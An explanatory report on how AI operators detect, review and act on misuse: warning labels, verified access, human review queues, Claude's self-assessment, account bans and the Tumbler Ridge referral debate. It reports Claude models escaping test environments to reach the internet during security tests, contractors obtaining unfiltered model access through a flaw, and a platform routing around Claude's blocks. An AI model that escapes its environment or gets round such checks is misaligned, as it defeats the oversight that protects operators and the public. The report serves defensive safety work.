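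This makes misjudging the user less harmful. The engineer gets much of what they need, while the extortionist gets little they couldn't find in a textbook. It may also help with softly worded requests, since the model has to consider what its answer would enable, however politely the user asks. Deciding how much detail is safe remains difficult. A model that includes one step too many gives partial help with a crime, and a user can combine the answers to several general questions. As with a refusal by the model itself, the operator gets no signal unless a separate guard flags the request.

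Operators can achieve something similar outside the model. Slack, the workplace messaging service, may block or modify a request that fails its checks, and an AI-generated reply usually guides the user toward something acceptable. If an employee asks who their least productive coworker is, Slack's assistant says it can't answer and may suggest a different question. Administrators can set the content filter to default or maximum, or turn it off if it blocks legitimate work such as searching for security information. Employees affected by false positives can ask their company's administrator to reduce them, but that administrator can also remove protection for everyone.

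The mildest response is to answer and warn the user. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tested a browser extension that sends each exchange with a chatbot to a second language model, by default from a different company. If the second model finds a problem, the extension adds a small label under the answer without blocking or changing it. Clicking the label opens an explanation and shows which passages caused the warning. The 14 categories include invented facts, flattery, private information and dual-use biology.

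Forty-five frequent chatbot users tried it for two weeks. Nearly all reported greater awareness of possible harms, but this didn't necessarily change their behavior noticeably. The study was small and relied on participants' own reports of awareness, so it offers only weak evidence that warnings protect people.

A false positive does very little harm when the filter only adds a warning, since a harmless user can ignore it and keep the answer. But people who see many irrelevant warnings stop paying attention to the useful ones. A warning can help when the user is the person at risk, for example if they are about to rely on invented medical advice. It gives almost no protection when the user intends the harm, because someone planning extortion with ransomware already knows it is dangerous and still gets the instructions.

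### Verified access for professionals

None of these responses gives the hospital's security engineer a complete answer from the most capable model. Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful uses of high-risk cyber work differ in who is doing the work and under what authorization. The request usually doesn't include that information. A verified-access program collects it in advance by checking a person or organization and then relaxing the filters for their account.

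Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program accepts applications from people whose legitimate defensive work the safeguards affect. Organizations that already use Opus 4.8 through the program can also use Opus 5 with fewer cyber restrictions. The program doesn't currently include the newer Opus 5.5. Anthropic describes the program as being for Opus models, so verification doesn't remove Fable 5's cyber filter.

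Mythos 5, the most capable model, runs without the classifiers that protect Fable 5. Anthropic offers it to a much smaller group, the vetted partners in Project Glasswing, who defend critical software. After the June export controls, Anthropic could restore access only for US organizations that the government had approved. It then worked with the government to extend access to others.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives verified organizations that do legitimate life sciences research access to the company's most capable models for internal research and development. The filters become more permissive for biological work but still apply. Relaxing them by subject makes sense, since someone verified as a biologist has no obvious need for help with malware. In February 2026, OpenAI opened a comparable program for security professionals, Trusted Access for Cyber, which relies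 on verifying users' identity.

With verification, a person checks the account instead of each flagged request. Suppose a penetration tester triggers 20 flags a day, 250 days a year. Reviewing all 5,000 requests at three minutes each would take 250 hours, and the tester would keep waiting for answers. Checking the tester's employer and purpose might take a few hours once, after which most requests could go through immediately. The reviewer can also ask for evidence that the requests don't contain, such as a company registration or a client contract.

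The system works less well for people without an institution behind them. A student, an independent researcher or the only computer technician at a small clinic may find it hard to prove a legitimate purpose, even if their work is just as useful. This is part of Lambert's complaint about AI research. He accepts that an operator may need to know its customers but thinks Anthropic should have set up a program for academics and nonprofit researchers before restricting the model.

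An operator also has to know who is using an account. The export controls required Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals, but it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. A verified account presents a similar problem if an employee misuses it or a criminal steals the password. Wrongly verifying an account can expose thousands of answers, compared with one when a reviewer wrongly approves a single request. Operators therefore need to keep monitoring verified accounts and withdraw the extra access if someone abuses it.

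## How human review of flagged requests works

Some flagged requests need a person's judgment, even when they come from an account the operator has verified. Chat services mostly review such requests after the AI has answered. Agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in other software for a user, can more often hold an action until a person decides whether to allow it.

### Reviewing a conversation after the answer

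Suppose a model has answered a question about documenting payments between companies, and a guard then flags the conversation as possible help with money laundering. The operator's software saves the conversation with the guard's score and the suspected category of harm, assigns the case a priority and puts it in a queue for human review. The user keeps chatting and usually doesn't know the conversation was flagged.

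The order of the queue matters because some cases lose more than others by waiting. In the cost rule for reviews after the answer, a review prevents a share s of the harm. If s falls overnight, the benefit of reading a case today instead of tomorrow is

p × m × (s today − s tomorrow)

where p is the probability that the request was harmful and m the cost of a harmful answer. Take two invented cases in which m is 1,000. In one, a user has received instructions for a poison, and the request has a 50% chance of being harmful. A reviewer can prevent only 10% of the harm, today or tomorrow, so a day's delay costs nothing. In the other, there is only a 10% chance that the user is running a fraud, but closing the account today would prevent 60% of the harm and closing it tomorrow only 30%. Here the delay costs 30. The reviewer should read the possible fraud first, although a queue sorted by the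 guard's confidence would put it last.

Long conversations take time to read, so a reviewer may start with a summary. Anthropic developed hierarchical summarization partly for this purpose, and also used it to sort its false alarms about nuclear weapons. A model summarizes each interaction and then summarizes the summaries, which gives reviewers an overview of how someone uses the system. Anthropic restricts access to the summaries as strictly as to the original text, since a summary can reveal just as much about a user. A summary can also omit the one sentence that makes a conversation dangerous, so a reviewer should read the original before taking serious action.

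The reviewer can also look at the account's history. The hospital's security engineer may have discussed the hospital's own logs, while an extortionist may have asked about several unrelated companies and drafted a ransom note.

The reviewer can then dismiss the flag, confirm it or pass the case to a specialist. A confirmed case may lead to a restriction on the account. The decision also gives engineers a labeled example for retraining the guard or resetting its threshold. The label "harmful" is too vague for this, because when the model refuses a harmful request, a guard that screens requests should flag the request, but a guard that screens answers should let the refusal through. The label is more useful if the reviewer also records whether the answer contained usable help and which rule it broke.

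### Holding an agent's action

An agent acts through tool calls, which instruct other software to do things such as send an email, buy a ticket or delete a file. To hold an action, the operator's software intercepts the tool call before it runs, saves the agent's place in the task and shows the proposed action to a person. If the person approves, the software runs the call. If the person rejects it, the software notifies the agent, which may try another way that may need checking too. If nobody responds in time, the software should usually cancel the action, because otherwise a reviewer's absence would count as approval.

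The reviewer has to see the exact action. A request to "delete old backups" is easy to approve, but a list of the files might show that one of them is the only copy. The approval should also cover only what the reviewer saw. If the agent edits a script after the reviewer approves it, or the price of a ticket doubles, the software should require a new approval. To check for changes, it can store the approved command and compare it with the one about to run.

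Waiting for review is usually less of a problem for an agent's request than for a chat message. Most people who ask a chatbot a question will have left after half an hour in a queue, so holding the request has much the same effect as refusing it. An agent often works in the background and may be able to continue with other steps while one is held. A ten-minute delay rarely spoils a purchase, but a mistaken deletion that goes ahead without review may be permanent. Delay matters more when tickets sell out in minutes, or when an overnight task stops at its first question and is still waiting in the morning.

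An agent's work also has natural points to pause for human review. If it reads 200 files and sends one email, a person needs to check only the email. A chat answer has no such point, because the text itself can do the harm.

Some systems block an action and alert a person who can investigate but can't let the action continue. After Claude models reached real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic built a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. According to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*, the classifier stops the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Giving the reviewer no way to approve the action makes sense for an escape attempt, which Anthropic has little reason to permit, but would be irritating for an unusual purchase.

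### When the user is the reviewer

Many agents ask their user to approve an action. This can catch the agent's mistakes, but it is almost useless when the request itself is harmful. A fraudster who tells an agent to move stolen money through five companies can approve each transfer when prompted. To prevent misuse, the decision has to go to someone independent of the user, such as the operator's staff or the compliance department of the bank making the transfer.

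Honest users may also approve actions without reading them. Indirect evidence suggests that people give agents more freedom as they get used to them. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports that the longest 0.1% of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, lasted under 25 minutes in October 2025 and over 45 minutes by January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, so gu-log attributes it to users' growing trust. But session length doesn't measure attention, since someone who lets an agent run for 45 minutes may still check the result line by line.

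A high approval rate would be weak evidence too. If one proposed action in 1,000 is harmful, a perfectly attentive user approves 99.9% of them and a careless one approves 100%. An operator can tell the two apart only by including test actions that a careful reader would reject, in an environment where approving them does no damage. Timing is another clue, since a user who approves a 40-line script in one second can't have read it.

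Asking users to approve fewer actions may stop more harm if users then read a larger share of the prompts. Suppose users reject 80% of the harmful actions they read about, and they read 20% of the prompts when they get 100 a day but 90% when they get five. If the 100 prompts cover every harmful action, they stop 16% of them, while the five prompts stop 72% of the harmful actions they cover. Five prompts a day are therefore better if they cover more than about 22% of the harmful actions, which a guard that picks the riskiest tool calls could probably achieve.

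### How Claude labels its own conversations

When human review happens after the model has answered, the conversations that need review must first be found among millions. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic announced in October and had used since June. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then writes a brief assessment of whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, and whether Claude refused. It also gives the conversation a priority score for human review and explains in one sentence what led to the assessment.

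Users don't see the self-assessment, and it doesn't block answers. Anthropic still relies on its real-time classifiers for that. According to Business Today, self-assessment runs on a large portion of Claude's traffic and is available on every model since Fable 5. Anthropic says it collects no additional data for this purpose, though it may keep flagged conversations for investigation.

The method takes little extra compute because Claude has just processed the conversation and its intermediate results are still in memory. A separate guard has to read all of a 20,000-token conversation, whereas Claude reads only the new instruction and writes a few more tokens. Prothom Alo's *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, a Bangladeshi newspaper report, gives figures of ten output tokens per check and less than 2% extra compute. Ten tokens are hardly enough for a sentence of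 explanation, so Claude probably writes the explanation only when it finds something to report.

Prothom Alo compares this extra compute with about 24% for an earlier Anthropic system and up to 16% for OpenAI's safeguards. The comparison with Anthropic's system is out of date, because the staged classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues describe need far less compute. But those classifiers cover a much narrower range of harms than self-assessment, which can flag anything that may break Anthropic's usage policy, including the money-laundering request.

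Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Claude Fable 5 by comparing it with a stronger prompted classifier, a general model that classifies conversations by following written instructions. At a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations the classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of those it labeled high priority.

These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier. If that classifier misses a harmful conversation, the test doesn't count it as a miss for self-assessment, so self-assessment could find less than 78% of all harmful conversations. Prothom Alo reports 78% as the share of harmful conversations found, without this qualification.

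Reviewers need the priority score at this false-positive rate. Suppose the stronger classifier would flag 1,000 of a million conversations, 100 of them as high priority. Self-assessment would flag 780 of those 1,000, including 94 of the 100 high-priority ones, but also nearly 10,000 others, so only about 7% of its flags would match the classifier's. With the priority score, reviewers could start with the most urgent cases and might never reach the rest. Some of the 10,000 might also be harmful, since Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. They have used those findings to improve their other classifiers.

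Prothom Alo reports that in August alone, the method found more than 100,000 incidents of child sexual abuse connected with a single customer. At three minutes each, reading them separately would take 5,000 hours. A case like this would overwhelm a queue that treats each conversation as a separate case, so reviewers have to judge the customer's activity as a whole from a sample.

Anthropic's researchers also removed examples of fraud and cyberattacks from the training data for self-assessment, and Claude still caught 90% of these cases. That is useful for fraud, which is too varied for a topic filter. But Claude had surely read a lot about fraud and hacking elsewhere in its training. The test is therefore good evidence that the method works without labeled examples of every harm, but weaker evidence that Claude would recognize misuse that nobody has written about.

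### Whether a model can judge what it has just written

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that self-assessment is circular. If a prompt has persuaded Claude to cooperate, Claude has to judge the conversation with that prompt still in its context. A small separate guard understands less but is isolated from whatever persuaded the main model.

The isolation is only partial because an exchange classifier also reads the persuasive text, though it is trained differently and may not have the same weaknesses. The objection is strongest if models answer harmful requests because they fail to recognize the harm. If they recognize the harm and answer anyway, asking them a separate question about safety could reveal that they recognize it.

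*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports that models often answered requests they had correctly identified as harmful, up to 30% of the time for Claude 3.7 and more than 50% for Mistral Large. Asking a general model whether a question was harmful also worked much better than the specialized products in the comparison. Claude 3.7 and Mistral Large are old, though, and developers may since have trained newer models to refuse whatever they recognize as harmful. The harmful requests that newer models still answer would then mostly be ones they misjudge.

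Karne's tests of Gemma suggest that this happens with indirect wording. But self-assessment also covers the answer, so it may still catch a politely worded request that led to a clearly harmful answer.

If the extortionist convinces Claude that they work for the hospital, the misuse is harder to catch because Claude's answer will look like legitimate help with security. If Claude flags the conversation, its explanation may repeat the false claim to the human reviewer as fact. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the method can miss harmful activity, especially when people deliberately try to evade it. The 78% agreement is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work against a determined attacker.

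An operator can keep some of the checking independent by running a separate guard on a random sample of the conversations that the model classified as harmless. O'Shei expects companies to combine self-assessment with fixed controls that the model's arguments can't override. For example, payment software could enforce a spending limit on an agent that makes purchases.

### Sorting images before people see them

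OpenAI uses a classifier in a similar way for images that may show child sexual abuse. Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* (November 2026) reports that the classifier examines what is visible in the image. The established method compares each image with digital fingerprints of known abusive material, so it can miss images that are new, altered or made with AI. OpenAI's classifier gives each image a risk score, which reviewers use to decide what to check first. It also indicates whether AI may have generated the image, which could help investigators work out whether a real child needs protection.

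In early internal tests, OpenAI found that the classifier could cut the number of images needing review by 48% while finding roughly as many abusive ones as its existing system. The images it flagged were therefore about twice as likely to show abuse. For example, if the existing system sent reviewers 1,000 images and 100 showed abuse, the classifier would send 520 with about the same 100, and precision would rise from 10% to 19%. The comparison doesn't measure how many abusive images both systems miss.

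Nearly all the images that the classifier removes from the queue are harmless, so it saves time, but the reviewers together still see about 100 abusive images. If the operator uses the time saved to give each reviewer more cases, distress could increase, because a reviewer who looks at 200 images in a shift would see about 38 abusive ones instead of 20. To reduce exposure, the operator has to shorten the time spent reviewing or change how the images are shown, for example by keeping them small, blurred or in gray until the reviewer needs more detail.

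OpenAI offers the classifier free to vetted organizations. It is also giving child-safety investigators in the US tools to search long chat logs and prepare timelines that link to the original sources. Kumari reports that OpenAI expects AI to reduce unnecessary exposure to abusive material during investigations. A summary may protect an investigator's well-being more than a risk score does, as long as the investigator can trust the summary without opening every source.

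### Conversations that never reached a reviewer

Review can also fail before anyone makes a judgment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed such a failure on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic first released models with blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025, but the classifiers didn't run on this traffic until April 2026. About 50,000 people generated roughly 133 million exchanges in that time, and most of these people could hold open-ended conversations.

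The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so reviewers had no records of the conversations. Anthropic could find the conversations later only from the raw transcripts. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors. According to the report, many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even a moderately capable person seeking a chemical or biological weapon, and Anthropic thinks such a person could probably have got a job at one of them.

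After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the eleven months and flag harmful biological content. The table shows where the 1,197 high-risk transcripts came from and what staff did with them.

| Origin of the transcript | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not reported |
| Deliberate testing for weaknesses (red-teaming) | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
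| Everything else | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either good or bad purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

That conclusion is plausible, but the search had weak points. It found nothing concerning in 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts, but at 95% confidence, up to about 36 of the 378 could still be concerning. These transcripts deserved particular attention because Anthropic itself named red-teaming as the kind of job that would have given a malicious contractor access, and the job also provides an excellent excuse for asking dangerous questions. Sonnet 5 searched what people wrote, so it may have missed indirect questions whose answers were more revealing.

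Separate controls for blocking and logging would have made the failure less serious, since reviewers could still have found dangerous conversations while the filter was off. An operator can also test the whole path by regularly sending a known harmful request through each product and checking that a case appears in the review queue. Even a count of flags would help. The later search found an average of 109 high-risk transcripts a month, so a count of zero on a platform this large should have raised suspicion.

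The report describes a second incident on the same platforms, revealed by an outside tip. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that gives programs access to a model, and had used Claude models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning of it. Anthropic thinks discovering the logging gap makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

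### Customers who review their own flags

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic opened a public test of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system for businesses that don't allow an AI company to keep or read their conversations. The customer's own security team reads them instead. Abdullahi explains in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that an automated monitor looks for signs of misuse across many requests. When it finds some, it creates a "Safety Case" that lists the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts.

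The transcripts stay in storage that the customer controls. The customer's security team reviews them and reports back to Anthropic, which receives data about the monitoring but can't read the prompts or answers. The team can also feed the cases into the software it already uses to track security alerts, to compare a flag with, say, a login from an unusual place.

A company's own security team has context that Anthropic's reviewers would lack. It can check whether an employee had permission to test a network, or ask. In the case of the hospital's security engineer, this could take a minute, while an outside reviewer might never find out.

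The arrangement works much worse if the customer is responsible for the misuse. A business that deliberately produces harmful material, or profits from users who do, has a reason to dismiss its own flags. The customer connected with 100,000 incidents of child sexual abuse would be a worrying candidate for such a system, whether it took part or failed to notice. Anthropic could still see that a customer had many cases or closed them suspiciously fast, and could limit its access, but it couldn't check the customer's decisions against the text. Vetting customers beforehand therefore matters more than it would if Anthropic read the transcripts.

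### How far reviewers can be trusted

Operators often check reviewers by giving the same cases to two people. The percentage on which they agree can be misleading when most cases are harmless. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two reviewers each call 10% of cases harmful and agree on 90% of all cases. If they decided at random at those rates, they would agree on 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Out of 1,000 cases, each reviewer would call 100 harmful, but only 50 of those would be the same cases.

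Agreement also depends on what reviewers are asked to judge. Karne's two reviewers had less trouble judging what a user requested than how explicit the request was. Reviewers will probably agree more often about whether an answer contains a recipe for a poison than about whether a user's intentions seem suspicious. When they keep disagreeing about the same kind of case, the written policy is often the cause, and the operator should clarify it before blaming the reviewers.

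Two reviewers who agree can both be wrong if neither understands the subject, as with a coded question about chemical reagents. An operator can use the guard's category to send each case to a specialist, but if the code words cause the guard to misclassify a request, it will go to the wrong specialist or to none. Specialists are also scarce, so general reviewers usually have to decide which cases to send them.

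Reviewers of such cases see the information the operator is trying to withhold. The contractor incidents suggest that an outside vendor's ordinary checks may not be enough for this work. An operator that outsources the review of conversations about biological weapons should vet those reviewers at least as carefully as the users it verifies for special access.

Heavy workloads affect accuracy as well as delay. People tend to miss what they are looking for more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. A reviewer who has dismissed 13 flags in a row may expect the 14th to be harmless too. One remedy is to add known harmful cases to the queue without telling reviewers which ones they are. This makes harmful cases less rare and shows how many the reviewers catch. A reviewer who confirms 40 of 50 such cases has an estimated recall of 80%, give or take 11 percentage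 points.

The guard's label can also influence the reviewer. A reviewer who sees "high priority: money laundering" and a fluent explanation may look for evidence that supports it, while one who sees "low priority" may dismiss the case quickly. Psychologists call excessive trust in a machine's judgment automation bias. An operator can measure it by hiding the label in a random share of cases. If reviewers confirm 60% of flags with the label and 35% without it, the label affects their decisions, but someone still has to examine the cases closely to find out which decisions were better.

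Deferring to the guard's label is particularly harmful if engineers train the guard on reviewers' decisions. If the guard wrongly flags novelists writing about poison and reviewers accept the label, those mistakes enter the training data as confirmed examples, and retraining will make the guard more confident in them. The operator could hide labels completely, but reviewers would take longer over each case. A reasonable compromise is to have reviewers record a first decision before they see the label, at least for cases that go into the training data.

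### How much of the work models can take over

Dave Willner, who sells an AI system for this kind of work, argues that models can replace most human review. If he means the number of conversations read, large operators already work this way. In the search of the contractor conversations, a model screened the messages from 133 million exchanges, and staff reportedly read 92 transcripts.

Anthropic did something similar when it looked for further cases of Claude reaching the internet during security tests. It first scanned the transcripts for signs such as public web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Human reviewers spending three minutes on each would have needed 460,000 hours, or about 230 years of full-time work. Claude found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

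But an earlier automated search had missed the set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Replacing human reviewers with models does not fix failures like this or the contractor logging gap, because the cases never reach a reviewer. It may make such failures harder to notice if nobody is left whose job is to investigate an empty queue.

The evidence that models can make the final decision is weaker. Zhang and colleagues compared self-assessment with another model's assessment and present it as a preliminary step, with priority given to human review. In Faulkner and colleagues' tests, even the best checking models had to leave about half of the guards' verdicts undecided. Models also struggle with some of the same distinctions as people. For example, the two models that labeled conversations for Pramod and colleagues sometimes disagreed about when the harm began.

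Human reviewers aren't necessarily better than a model at the hard cases, if the model is compared fairly, with a busy reviewer who has three minutes. A model doesn't get tired, costs little per case and isn't distressed by what it reads, at least not in the way a person is. It may well be more accurate than a human reviewer on common cases with a clear policy, such as students' biology homework flagged by a broad filter.

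An operator can test this on its own queue by giving the same few hundred cases to its reviewers and to a model, without showing either the other's decisions. Specialists can then settle the disagreements and check a sample of the cases where both agree. The operator should report results separately for each category of harm, since a model that handles homework questions perfectly might still wrongly dismiss a rare conversation about reagents. If the model matches the reviewers in a category, it could then dismiss that category's low-priority flags on its own, while people continue to read a random sample of what it dismisses.

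## What follows a review: account action, reports and appeals

When a reviewer confirms that someone asked for help moving the proceeds of a fraud, the operator must decide what to do about the account. It can warn the user, tighten its filters for that account, suspend it, close it or report the person to an authority. Most of these steps also affect the user's later requests, including harmless ones. A mistake therefore does more harm than wrongly blocking one request, so the operator needs better evidence.

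### From a warning to a ban

A warning may be enough for a user who didn't know the rules, but an extortionist will probably word the next request more carefully. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* describes a stronger step that lets the user keep their account. The company may apply "enhanced safety filters" to people who repeatedly break its policies, making its detection models more sensitive for them. It removes the filters after a period with few or no violations.

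The same score can justify different treatment for different users because their base rates of harmful requests differ. The loose threshold in the earlier example has 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, about 7% of flags at that threshold are correct. For a user with several confirmed violations, perhaps one request in 20 is harmful, which makes about 81% of flags correct. The operator can reasonably block that user's requests at a score where it would answer most other users' requests or send them to a reviewer.

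This reasoning fails if the earlier violations were false alarms. A filter that mistakenly flags a novelist for writing about poison will do so repeatedly, and an operator that counts every flag would then apply stricter filters to a user it already misjudges. Operators should count only violations that a person has confirmed. Anthropic doesn't specify on its page how many violations trigger the stricter filters or whether anyone confirms them first, though it acknowledges that its safety features produce both false positives and false negatives.

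A suspension stops all use for a limited time. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced one for users who try to obtain or generate sexual material involving children. Kumari reports that ChatGPT removes the flagged conversation and pauses the user's access for 24 hours. The user also sees a warning about the harm such material does, even when AI-generated, and is directed to specialist support. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, closure of the account and a report to the police.

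The flag itself appears to trigger the pause, so the pause can begin before anyone has read the conversation. Reviewers then have a day to decide whether to take more serious action, and the user can do no further harm through that account in the meantime. A harmless user loses a day's access, which is annoying but recoverable. If the conversation is removed, a user who wants to contest the flag may no longer have the text, so the operator needs to keep a copy for reviewers and any later appeal.

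OpenAI goes straight to a ban when it finds that someone has used its tools to help commit violence. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), this may include closing the person's other accounts and trying to detect new ones. How much a ban achieves depends heavily on that last part. If p is the probability that the user is misusing the account, V the value of the account to a harmless user, H the harm the account would do if it stayed open, and q the share of that harm a ban prevents, then a ban is worthwhile when

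p > V / (V + q × H)

Suppose V is 100 and H is 1,000. If a ban prevents all the harm, the operator should ban when the probability is above about 9%. If most banned users return under another name and the ban prevents only 10% of the harm, the threshold rises to 50%. An operator that can't recognize returning users should therefore require stronger evidence before banning, since harmless people banned by mistake are the least likely to return under another name.

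V is much larger for business accounts because one account may serve thousands of people through a company's chatbot, and closing the account over one user's conversation would cut off everyone else. If the company isn't responsible, the operator can first ask the company to deal with the user.

### What a single request doesn't show

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes several operations that a guard could hardly have recognized from one exchange. In one, a procurement manager in Russia used Claude to find suppliers, request price quotes and draft tender documents. Each request looked ordinary, but the same account was also used to write briefings that described the purchases to a director as a way around European trade controls.

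In another case, an app studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to play many of the people on them. Anthropic found over 4,700 of these invented characters, which talked with at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary role-play product. No single conversation showed that the studio advertised its service as fully human or charged users to keep chatting, so an exchange classifier would have correctly labeled a conversation as flirtation.

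Anthropic gives a fuller account of an investigation that began in May 2026, when its biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed altering the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could help it spread and evade the immune system. Such research can contribute to a vaccine or produce a more dangerous virus. An automatic system would have taken no further action after withholding the answer.

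Although the classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the request, Anthropic still reviewed it. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they intended to do the work at a military research institute. That combination worried the company enough to start a wider investigation.

Investigators linked the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform routed its traffic through the US to disguise its origin and used a Zero Data Retention service to hide the content. Its developers also used Claude for their own work, through accounts outside that service. In those accounts, they described academic researchers as customers who were sensitive to Claude's blocks, and they built a fallback to a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse.

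By the end of May, Anthropic had banned every account it could link to the platform and worked with partners to take down the relays that hid the platform's location. It also informed government authorities and the other affected AI companies. The operator returned within days. Within weeks, it was developing the platform through ordinary subscriptions under new identities, and its customers were still reaching Claude through other companies. Anthropic continues to ban accounts as it finds them.

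The block prevented one answer, but only the review uncovered the platform. The bans were much less effective, and q seems likely to be low for any organized group that can buy new accounts.

Account-level evidence can also mislead. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A reviewer who treated a link to such an institution as proof of harm would have misjudged most of these efforts. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists in its published cases intended harm, and it withheld their names because identifying them could endanger them or their laboratories.

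### The account that OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge attack

A police report is the most serious of these steps, and one case has dominated the debate about when to file one. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two relatives at home and six people at a secondary school before dying by suicide. According to the Government of British Columbia (2026), 27 others were wounded. OpenAI had banned a ChatGPT account belonging to the attacker in June 2025 but hadn't told the police.

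In a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, describes two stages of review. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether its holder had broken the usage policy and whether to refer the case to the police. They decided to ban the account but not to refer the case. In a statement quoted in The Star's *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026), the company said the account was flagged by systems that look for misuse "in furtherance of violent activities".

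Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the conversations, which O'Leary doesn't describe, contained scenarios of gun violence and that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. OpenAI has confirmed that it considered a referral, but the number of employees comes from the Journal's anonymous sources.

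OpenAI's threshold for a referral was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to a company statement reported in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). O'Leary writes that the reviewers found no credible and imminent planning. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that the company contacted them only after the attack, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026).

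Credibility concerns how likely someone is to act, and imminence concerns how soon. A rule that requires both will miss a person who is likely to act in several months, and here the attack came seven or eight months after the ban. Requiring imminence makes some sense if the operator can keep watching and reconsider later, but by closing the account, OpenAI gave up its main way of noticing that the risk was growing.

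The attacker also had a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after the attacker's name became public, and then reported it to the police. The ban without a referral therefore did little to protect anyone, and it may have left OpenAI thinking it had dealt with the problem.

O'Leary lists several changes. Mental health and behavioral experts now help assess difficult cases. The referral criteria no longer require the user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and OpenAI would now refer the banned account if it discovered the account today. The company also promised a direct contact point for Canadian police, better detection of repeat violators and periodic reviews of the thresholds that its automated systems use.

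Some of these changes apparently began before the attack, since O'Leary, writing 16 days after it, dated the work with experts to "several months ago". If the looser criteria were already in use, rechecking recent bans against them might have identified the account. An operator that lowers its referral threshold can recheck old bans fairly easily, because they already have a reviewer's notes and there are far fewer of them than flags.

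Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Police had already visited the home several times over mental health concerns, according to Castanet. Officers who knew that history might have seen more significance in OpenAI's information than reviewers who saw only the conversations, but a referral might still have changed nothing.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", the German broadcaster DW reports. *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (Bruno, 2026) reports that victims' families have sued the company and that the province filed its own lawsuit in California on September 21. No court had yet found OpenAI legally responsible when Bruno wrote that month.

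### What the law requires

Section 2258A of Title 18 of the US Code requires online providers that learn of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it as soon as reasonably possible to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which forwards reports to the police. The section doesn't require providers to search for such material. Reporting is optional when someone may be planning an offense of this kind.

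The enforcement data in the August 2025 and January 2026 editions of Anthropic's Transparency Hub show how much the number of reports depends on detection. Anthropic reported 613 items to NCMEC in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second. Over the same period, it began using classifiers alongside its older method, which could recognize only known images. Growth in users probably explains some of the rise. But a provider that never looked for this material would have had very little to report and would still have complied with the law.

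Federal law has no comparable general duty for threats of violence. Section 2702 of the same title, part of the Stored Communications Act, allows the providers it covers to disclose messages to the authorities if they believe in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. OpenAI's emphasis on imminent risk resembles this condition, and the law may be one reason for it.

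Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires more of hosting services, which store information for their users. They must promptly inform the authorities if they become aware of information suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has taken place or is likely to, even if it isn't imminent. It isn't settled how far the Act applies to private conversations with a chatbot. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the features of Claude that the company considers within the Act's scope.

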